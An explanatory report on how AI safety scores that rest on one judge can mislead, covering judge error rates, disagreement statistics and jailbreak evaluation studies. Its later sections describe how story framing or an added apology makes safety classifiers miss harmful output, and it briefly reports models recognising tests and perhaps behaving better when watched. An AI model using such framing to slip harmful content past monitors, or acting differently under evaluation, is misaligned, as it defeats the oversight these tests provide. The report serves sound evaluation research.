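# Safety scores that rest on a single judge, and how to report their uncertainty

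## How a safety score is made and what it is taken to show

A headline safety score is a percentage, such as "98% safe", that summarizes how an artificial intelligence system behaved in a safety test. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these scores when they release a new model. The scores usually appear in a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and safeguards. Each score is calculated from hundreds or thousands of verdicts, each on whether one response was harmful. Often a single evaluator, which researchers call the judge, gives all the verdicts. The judge may be a word-matching rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

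Developers use different names for the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for the model when programmers access it through an interface without standing instructions, and 99.53% for the same model on its consumer chat site. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under the company's own policies. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a system's safeguards, OpenAI's *path to astra* gives the share of requests that the model refused. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Academic studies usually report the reverse, an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

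Safety scores inform decisions such as whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety tests. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

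### From prompts to a percentage

A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities. Anthropic reduces it to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Testers ask this question many times and average the answers.

A safety score starts with a set of prompts. For the Fable 5.1 score, Anthropic used harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI built its main set from difficult conversations in its production data, choosing cases that its existing models did not handle well. Public test sets are fairly small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies used only 40 or 50 of the prompts available.

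Next, the testers run the system under test, which is the model plus any safeguards that are switched on. Small changes in settings can affect the result. When Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, the attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's recommended formatting and on 47% after they removed the system message, the block of standing instructions that precedes the user's text.

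The judge then reads each response with the prompt that produced it and labels the response as either harmful or not harmful. It needs the prompt because the same text can be a harmless reply to one request and dangerous compliance with another.

Averaging is simple if each prompt produces one response. If testers sample many responses per prompt, they must choose a rule for combining them, and that rule can affect the score more than anything else does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case in which an attack counts as successful if any one of 392 responses is harmful. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, with no change to the model.

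Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test prompts once each, and the judge flags 20 of the responses as harmful. The flagged share is 2%, so the developer publishes "98% safe".

A system that refused every request would score 100% on such a test but be useless, so both companies also test how often their models refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic measured this over-refusal rate at 0% for the bare Fable 5.1 model.

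### Who or what does the judging

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. A response that contains "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. This rule takes almost no compute and anyone can inspect it, but it detects only the wording of a refusal, and a response can refuse politely and then give harmful content. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Fable 5.1 declined to name a requested injection dose and then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. A phrase list would have counted that response as a refusal. Anthropic's grading, which the company describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many responses of this type for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use.

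A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples so that it learns to sort new responses the same way. Testers can instead give a general-purpose language model the prompt, the response and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, and ask it for a verdict. They can change the standard by rewriting the criteria, with no new training. Human judges range from lay raters, who follow plain-language instructions and may be unable to tell whether a chemical recipe would work, to specialists in the field or in the developer's rules. Anthropic has internal policy experts read transcripts in each domain to describe the model's behaviour beyond what the score shows. Beyer and colleagues point out that even human judges may raise false alarms.

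Word matching was a common way to judge responses in 2023, when Zou and colleagues used it to study automatically generated jailbreaks. Purpose-built classifiers spread in 2024 with two public test suites, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which each included a fine-tuned judge. General-purpose language models with a prompt template have since become common. These periods overlap, because Huang and colleagues had already trained their own classifier in 2023, and by 2025 Beyer and colleagues found all of these approaches in use, along with papers that did not specify their judge.

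Automated judges replaced human raters because tests need too many verdicts too quickly for people to supply them. One well-known attack, PAIR, can take up to 60 attempts on a single prompt, and each attempt needs a verdict before the attacking model writes the next one. A test with 100 prompts could therefore require 6,000 verdicts for one system, most of them within seconds. Beyer and colleagues strongly criticise automated judges, partly because two judges can score the same responses quite differently, but they also present the opposing case that these judges are "the only practical and scalable approach available". That case seems right for most of the labelling, but it doesn't settle how far the labels should be trusted.

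### The judge's verdict and the truth

In the running example, the developer knows that the judge flagged 20 responses and passed 980, and wants to know how many of the 1,000 were in fact harmful by the stated definition. The harmful fraction is the true unsafe rate, written π, and the flagged share, written f, is an estimate of it. The table shows one hypothetical way the two could differ.

| | Harmful by the stated definition | Harmless by the stated definition | Total |
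|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) | 20 |
| Judge passes | 10 (false negatives) | 970 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a harmful response, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a harmless response, here 970 out of 975, or about 99.5%. The flagged share is 2.0%, while the true unsafe rate is 2.5%.

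The flagged share collects two streams, the harmful responses that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as a formula, which in the present notation reads:

f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

With the table's values, correctly flagged harmful responses contribute 1.5 percentage points (0.60 × 0.025) to the flagged rate, and false alarms contribute the other 0.5. Other judges would also raise 20 flags on very different systems. A judge that never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful responses would flag 20 when 40 were harmful, a true unsafe rate of 4%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag 20 when none was harmful. The developer could publish "98% safe" in all three cases, and a reader could not tell them apart from that figure alone.

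### One instrument, one organisation

"Single judge" can mean the instrument that labels the responses, as in the table, or the organisation that writes the prompts, sets up the system, picks the instrument and decides which results to publish. The number of instruments doesn't depend on who runs the test, since an outside laboratory may use one classifier and a developer may run its own test with five.

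The organisation that runs the evaluation is very often the model's developer. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house, with outside groups contributing in particular areas of risk. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the industry's testing stays inside the companies that build the models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that outsiders bring specialist knowledge and new ways to probe a system, and that system cards can give little detail on how developers reached their results.

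Using more classifiers may reduce labelling errors, but it does not fix a narrow choice of prompts or a convenient definition of harm. An outside evaluator can question both, but its scores will have the same labelling errors if it uses the developer's classifier.

### Five assumptions between the score and "this system is safe"

Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim that people tend to conflate. "The judge passed 980 of these 1,000 responses" is descriptive, and nobody needs to dispute it. "About 2% of this system's responses to prompts like these are harmful" is inferential, because it also covers responses the judge hasn't seen. "This system is safe", or "safer than that one", is evaluative, and it also depends on whether the quantity measured is a sensible indicator of safety. Moving from the descriptive claim to the evaluative one takes five assumptions. Each can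 fail while the other four hold, and the sections below examine them in turn.

1. The verdicts are right. This presupposes a definition of harm against which a verdict could be right or wrong. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) treats safety as a plural concept that shifts with the domain, the law and local norms, and Beyer and colleagues likewise hold that no universally valid definition of harmfulness exists. They cite drug-related questions in a widely used test set that concern acts illegal in only some jurisdictions. Precision alone is no cure. Chouldechova and colleagues offer the rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which any judge could apply without error and which has nothing to do with safety.

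2. The judge's errors do not favour one system over another. If a judge made the same errors at the same rates on every system, its scores could mislead about the level of harm and still rank the systems correctly, provided it did better than chance. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the ranking breaks. In their example half of the responses from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet one system has an expected attack success rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. The figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, against 90% and 70% on the second. The overall accuracy is identical, and the gap of 14 points comes entirely from the mix of errors.

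3. There are enough independent test cases. A different draw of 1,000 prompts would have produced a somewhat different count. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that, over many repetitions of the test, it contains the true value 95% of the time. For 20 flags in 1,000 the standard exact method gives roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. For 75 successes in 150, the example that Beyer and colleagues use, it gives 41.7% to 58.3%. Both calculations treat every case as a fresh draw, which tests often violate. Anthropic generates 160 conversations for its new influence-operations test from sixteen scenarios, ten conversations each. Ten variations on one scenario carry less information than ten unrelated scenarios, so the effective sample may be much nearer to sixteen than to 160.

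4. The average hides no concentrated or severe failure. The 20 flagged responses could be scattered over every topic, or they could all come from a group of 50 prompts on one topic, where the system would then fail 40% of the time. Real scores do bunch in this way. The bare Fable 5.1 model scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, and the company traced most of the gap to a single domain, illegal substances. An average also gives a mildly careless answer the same weight as working instructions for a weapon.

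5. The tested system and prompts stand for the deployed system and its use. Both developers ran the evaluations described here without the additional safeguards that protect the public product, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard prompts do not represent average traffic. These choices tend to make the score look worse than everyday use would. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can push the other way if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict as a result. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research,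 told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test.

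## How far the score moves when the judge changes

Testers can check a judge's verdicts without knowing which responses are actually harmful. They give the same responses to a second judge and compare the scores. If the scores differ, at least one must be wrong under any single definition of harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two systems. The figures come from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who attacked two Anthropic models and scored the results with both a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. Under the rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of prompts for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. Under the ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer. These models are old, and the percentages have no bearing on current systems.

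When the judge changed, Sonnet's rate fell by 4 points and Haiku's rose by 40. If both rates had risen by 40 points, both models would have looked much less safe, but their order would have stayed the same. A ranking reverses when the difference between the two systems' changes is larger than the original gap between their rates. Here the changes differed by 44 points, and the original gap was 16.

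### Why raw agreement misleads when harm is rare

Two judges can give the same score while flagging different responses, so researchers compare their verdicts one response at a time. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses on which both judges give the same verdict. If Judge A and Judge B each flag 30 of the same 1,000 responses, with 15 flagged in common, their raw agreement is 97%.

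| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Judge A passes | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 970 responses, or 97%, and either judge alone would give a score of "97% safe". But each judge flagged only half of the responses that the other flagged. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 955 responses that both judges passed. Because each judge flagged only 30 responses, they would still agree on 94% of responses even if they had no flags in common.

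Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If A and B placed their flags independently, they would both flag 0.09% of the responses (0.03 × 0.03) and both pass 94.09% (0.97 × 0.97), so chance agreement is 94.18%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was available above chance:

κ = (0.97 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If harm were common, and each judge flagged 500 of 1,000 responses with 485 in common, raw agreement would again be 97%, but kappa would be 0.94.

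Kappa can also mislead. Suppose a strict judge flags 30 of the 1,000 responses, and a loose judge flags those 30 and 270 others. Kappa is then only about 0.13. A low kappa may therefore mean that two judges apply different thresholds, or that they flag largely unrelated responses. The four counts in the table show which is happening.

### Several judges on the same responses

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared four judges using PandaGuard, their software framework for testing jailbreaks. The test covered 49 models, 19 attack methods and 100 harmful requests. The rule-based judge counted an attack as failed if the response began with one of 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or even "Hello!", and as successful otherwise. The other three were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which all received the same written instructions.

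The rule-based judge gave higher attack success rates than the language models in every category of harm and against every defence. Its kappa with them ranged from 0.071 to 0.126. Those values are close to the kappa between the loose and strict judges above, so much of the disagreement may come from the rule-based judge flagging far more responses. Shen and colleagues trace the gap to two definitions of a successful jailbreak, one based on the absence of a refusal and the other on harmful content.

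Word matching can also give the lower rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues in which a word-matching judge scored one jailbreak at 0% on every model, while the judge Mei's team proposed scored it as high as 43%, even on GPT models. Because the error can go in either direction, a reader cannot convert a word-matching score into a language-model score by adding a fixed correction.

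The three language models agreed with one another only moderately, even with identical instructions. GPT-4o was stricter than the other two, particularly on expert advice and government decision-making. All four judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm, where useful general information is harder to separate from help with a crime.

More recent judges also disagree. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 3,738 conversations to six judges, including GPT-5-mini and several safety classifiers. For each pair of judges, they calculated the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. When two judges flag equally often, phi equals kappa, so Judges A and B above would have a phi of 0.48. Every pair correlated positively but only moderately, and judges of the same type also differed. All the conversations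 came from one model the team had trained to resist jailbreaks. The reported scores imply that GPT-5-mini flagged only about 5% of them, so harm was rare here as well.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of judge disagreement. The team, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), used GPT-4o-mini to answer 300 requests for decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant should get a credit card, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They then machine-translated every prompt and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

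Six language models judged each response by answering yes or no on six criteria. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command A. The table shows their agreement in English as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two judges. Raw agreement is in brackets.

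| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Does it handle cultural cues well? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

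The judges gave matching verdicts on whether regulated advice was safe 74% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their raw agreement on whether the response explained its decision was almost the same, but alpha was 0.54 because the yes and no answers were more evenly balanced. Alpha for the safety of advice was near zero in all six languages, while alpha for overt harm ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. The higher values for overt harm should be read with some caution, since GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests and refusals are easy to recognise.

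Much of the disagreement about advice comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It rated most of the advice responses unsafe, and its safety verdicts matched the other judges' only 45% of the time on average, compared with 79% to 85% for each of the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated every advice response safe. A tester using only one judge would therefore have reported a safety score of 100% for these responses with GPT-4o-mini but below 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

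The judges' instructions partly explain this, since they list "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an example of unsafe content. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar reason for its verdicts, so it may have applied the instructions more literally than the other judges did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no reference labels from people, so their figures show how much the judges disagreed but not which judge was right.

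### The same judge, run again

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable option, so many testers assume its verdicts will repeat exactly.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool does not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. At that setting, verdicts on responses near the boundary between pass and fail changed across identical runs. In the worst cases, they split almost evenly over 20 runs.

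Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not remove them. Even when Tamba forced greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its top choice, one or two of the items still changed. A plausible cause is that tiny numerical differences between runs on a provider's servers can decide a near tie. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so testers who use them as judges cannot reduce flips by setting it to 0.

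Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, but the results rest on 7 borderline items, so they show that flips happen but not how often they happen in a typical test. Flips may have little effect on the score of a large test. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 responses in the running example are borderline and that the judge flags each with a 50% probability. The number of flags would usually fall between 17 and 23 instead of exactly 20, and the score between 97.7% and 98.3%. That could erase a lead of a few tenths of a point. Flips matter more where one verdict on one response decides whether a system passes.

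Other repeat tests found the same effect of temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which language-model judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Repeating the whole evaluation adds another source of variation, because the tested model may write new responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) always used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and had the tested models answer 876 prompts repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% when the tested model's temperature went from 0 to 1. To measure the judge's own variation, testers have to save the responses and judge the same text again.

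Small changes in wording can also alter a verdict. In the Canadian and Singaporean study, one response estimated an applicant's credit score as between 700 and 750, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe. The researchers also had each advice response rewritten in ten ways, such as more formally or more briefly, while keeping its content. Gemini's safety verdicts matched in 78% of the comparisons between versions.

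GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched 99% of the time across the rewritten versions, but its alpha was only 0.13 because it called nearly everything safe. A judge that called everything safe would match 100% of the time without detecting any harm.

### New instructions, a new threshold or a new version

Testers can keep the same judge and still change the score by asking it a different question. GPT-4o-mini classified all of the regulated-advice responses as safe and none as refusals. These responses would score 0% if a developer counted only refusals as safe, and 100% if it asked whether the content was harmful. Most changes of wording will have a much smaller effect, but a single clause, such as the one on regulated domains, can determine the score for a whole category of responses.

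Many judges give a grade instead of a yes or no, so testers must also choose a threshold. In PandaGuard, the language-model judges rated each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a judge gives 20 of the 1,000 responses in the running example a 10 and another 30 an 8 or 9. The developer could publish "98% safe" with a threshold of 10 or "95% safe" with a threshold of 8.

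A threshold can also turn small differences in grading into opposite verdicts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge graded 30 prompt-and-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The five grades for a pair typically had a standard deviation of 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. A one-point difference in one response's grade has little effect on an average over many responses, but it can move that response across a threshold.

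The same problem arises over time when a developer replaces the judge with a newer version. If the published score rises from 97% to 98% and the judge has also changed, readers cannot tell whether the system improved. PandaGuard provides indirect evidence that this matters, because three judge models with identical instructions and the same threshold gave different success rates. Two versions of one model may differ less than those three did, but a developer would have to check. It could run the new judge on the older system's saved responses, which would take 1,000 extra verdicts in the running example. Shen and colleagues make such a check possible for others by giving the release date of their GPT-4o judge, 20 November 2024, rather than only a label like "ChatGPT judge".

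### When the ranking survives

The ranking can stay the same when the judge changes. Ma and colleagues trained small models to resist jailbreaks spread over several messages and compared their method with six others. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, their best version of the open model Qwen3-8B averaged 93.4% safe across five test sets. The strongest competing method reached 85.7%, and the original model 46.1%. They report that their method kept its lead under all six judges, although the judges often disagreed about individual conversations. Such disagreements can cancel out in an average if they affect all systems about equally. If the lead over the strongest competitor held, no change of judge can have narrowed it by more than 7.7 points.

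The trained model probably made it easier for the judges to agree because it refused much more readily than the original, and judges agree more easily on a plain refusal than on a partial answer. On one test of harmless requests, its refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. The six judges were also not fully independent of the systems they scored, since one of them, the HarmBench classifier, had supplied the training signal for one of the team's two methods. However, the model that scored 93.4% came from the other method, which used no judge in training.

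A new judge is more likely to change the ranking when the gap between models is small. On the hardest test set, 537 conversations with jailbreaks written by people, the same model scored 75.2% and its closest competitor 70.9%. Sampling alone gives each score a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so even a modest difference in how a new judge treated the two models could reverse their order.

The sycophancy test also gives some support for stable rankings. The judge's average grades had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy at all three temperatures, even though the spread in individual grades grew. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, and the test repeated one judge instead of using a second one.

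Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places despite being 16 points apart, so the size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation. They probably changed places because one judge measured the wording of a refusal and the other measured the content of the response. In the study by Ma and colleagues, all six judges were used to detect harmful help, with broadly similar definitions of it. A ranking is most likely to survive a change of judge when the judges share a definition of harm, the systems fail in similar ways and the gap between their scores is large.

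## Errors that favour some systems and some kinds of answer

Rearranging the formula for the flagged share shows why a judge still ranks two systems correctly if its error rates are the same on both:

f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

The first term, the false-alarm rate, is the same for both systems, so it cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other. The difference is then the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. A judge with a J of 0.6 would shrink a true gap of 5 points to 3. Individual verdicts also vary by chance, but this variation averages out as the number of responses grows.

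*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ways of training a model to be safer, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, and the published counts imply that 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it passed. The paper concludes that its reported gap between two training methods is, if anything, too small. That follows only if the judge missed harm at the same rate for both methods, which an overall agreement figure cannot show.

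If a judge misses more harmful responses from one system than from another, two equally safe systems can get different scores. Suppose two systems each give 25 harmful responses in 1,000, but the second opens its harmful responses with an apology. The judge catches 80% of the plain harmful responses and 40% of the apologetic ones, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses from either system. It would flag about 25 responses from the first system and 15 from the second, giving them safety scores of 97.5% and 98.5%. Running 100,000 prompts would narrow the confidence interval around this false difference but would not remove it.

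### Accuracy that depends on the model and the prompt

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how much judge accuracy varies in practice. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B, and the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. They prompted the models in five ways, from direct harmful requests to automated methods that try thousands of variants of a request. Four classifiers built to detect harmful output, including the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, then judged the responses.

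People rated the responses on a five-point scale, where 5 meant full compliance and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The team rated 2,370 responses and paid outside labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz to rate the other 4,272. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful.

The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every combination of model and prompting method. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was not much higher, at 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions.

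Judging accuracy varied with both the model and the prompt. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the larger Gemma. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so a tester could not apply the same correction for prompting method to both models. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall.

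A badly chosen threshold can make a good judge look poor, so the team also calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and at 0.48 no threshold would have made it useful.

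The judges' accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. When Schwinn and colleagues kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%. They propose using these requests as a test set, which would give more reliable scores but could leave out the subtler harms that judges are worst at recognising.

### False alarms and the ranking of attacks

Schwinn's team also showed that the errors can change a ranking. They multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In the running example, 15 of the 20 flagged responses are harmful, so precision is 75%. In one comparison, the method with the highest success rate before the correction had the lowest after it. That method tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response.

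Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten flags, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success because of the judge's errors. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, a single flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, while a set of ten has a 92% chance of including at least one harmful response.

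They also tracked attacks that revise a prompt step by step. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as these attacks progressed, which suggests that the later steps did not produce more dangerous content. However, the team only labelled responses that a judge had already flagged, which weakens this evidence and, as they acknowledge, could explain why harm was already fairly high at the start.

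Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the running example, this lowers the estimate from the flagged share of 2.0% to 1.5%, further from the true unsafe rate of 2.5%. The corrected ranking of attacks may also be wrong. If the judge often misses the harmful responses an attack produces, that attack would look weaker than it is. A full correction also needs the judge's sensitivity.

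Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared HarmBench's classifier with three small general-purpose models that received a short rubric. Gao tested them on 596 responses, each labelled by three people, from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate the classifier. The published figures imply that about 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful. The last column of the table, calculated from the same figures, gives the attack success rate that each judge would have produced.

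| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, which is very close to the human figure because this judge missed almost no harmful responses. The same correction lowers the Qwen2.5-3B judge's rate from 3.0% to 2.7%. That judge missed 94% of the harmful responses, which its high precision does not reflect.

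Gao did not tune the rubric, so the low sensitivities may partly reflect its wording. Gao also chose small models that anyone can run on free hardware, so the sensitivities may not be typical of the large models that developers use as judges.

### What "coin flip" does and does not cover

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that current judges are on average "no better than a random coin flip" in tests with adversarial prompts. In their study, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell as low as 45%, while Gao reports 90% accuracy for the same classifier. Much of the difference is probably due to which responses the classifier judged in each study.

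People in the coin-flip study labelled only responses that another classifier, the StrongREJECT judge, had already scored as harmful, because most attempts end in a plain refusal and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. This filtering also removed the responses that are easiest to judge. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, and a judge labels 99% of those correctly but only 55% of the other 50. Its overall accuracy is still about 97%. A judge could therefore do well on ordinary output and be close to chance on the difficult responses, which include most of the harmful ones and so have a large influence on the safety score.

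The balanced subset also matters because a judge that passed everything would have been right on 78% of the full set of 6,642 labelled responses, of which people rated 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful. The paper reverses the two percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the balanced subset needed 1,373 harmful responses and the paper reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

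In those counts, nearly four in five of the responses were false alarms by StrongREJECT, judged by the human labels. The exact share depends on which attacks and models supplied the responses, but so many false alarms are a serious problem for any study that used this judge alone on similar material.

All four judges in the accuracy comparison were dedicated classifiers, so the study gives little evidence about how a large general-purpose model with a rubric would have done. Its best-supported finding is that a judge's accuracy on one set of responses may not hold for another model or attack. Gao's results are consistent with that, since the HarmBench classifier did best on data collected to validate it.

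### Apologies, stories and other matters of style

Differences in style between models can mislead a judge even when the content is the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful. Four open safety classifiers then judged every version.

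The story versions caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 as stories. Google's ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35. Meta's Llama Guard 3 went from 2 misses to 1, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

These changes would have moved the scores in opposite directions. Counting correct flags and false alarms together, the HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses and 39 of the stories, while Llama Guard flagged 54 and 58. A system that answered with stories would therefore look 16 points safer under the HarmBench classifier and 4 points less safe under Llama Guard. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because only 50 of the responses were harmful, though comparing versions of the same responses makes the test more sensitive than comparing two separate samples would.

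Adding an apologetic refusal can have a similar effect. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of otherwise unchanged harmful text, the three general-purpose models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct flags, although the highest figure rests on only 16 responses. The HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. It reversed only 1.5% when Gao introduced the text as dialogue from a novel, even though rewriting whole responses as stories had caused many misses in the study by Eiras and colleagues. Resistance to one change of style evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to a similar one. The refusals sometimes misled people too. Gao's two annotators disagreed on five of 80 altered responses, and in two of those cases the refusal had misled one of them.

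Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how much an apology affects a judge's choice between two answers, using 11 general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier as judges. In the first test, each judge compared a response with the same response plus an apology, and the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time. Cohere's Command R tended to choose the version without it, while the larger Command R Plus nearly always chose a tie.

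The second test was closer to real use. Judges compared answers from two different models, first as written and then with an apology added to every answer from one model. The apology moved that model's win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points at most. It makes sense that the effect was smaller than in the first test, because two different answers give the judge much more content to compare. Swapping the order of the answers moved some win rates by up to 29 points, but testers can cancel that effect by running both orders. They have no similar way to cancel the effect of apologies when one model really does apologise more often.

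Agreement with people did not predict which judges would resist these effects. If most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can score well on agreement by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore treat human agreement and robustness as separate properties, so a tester would need to check both.

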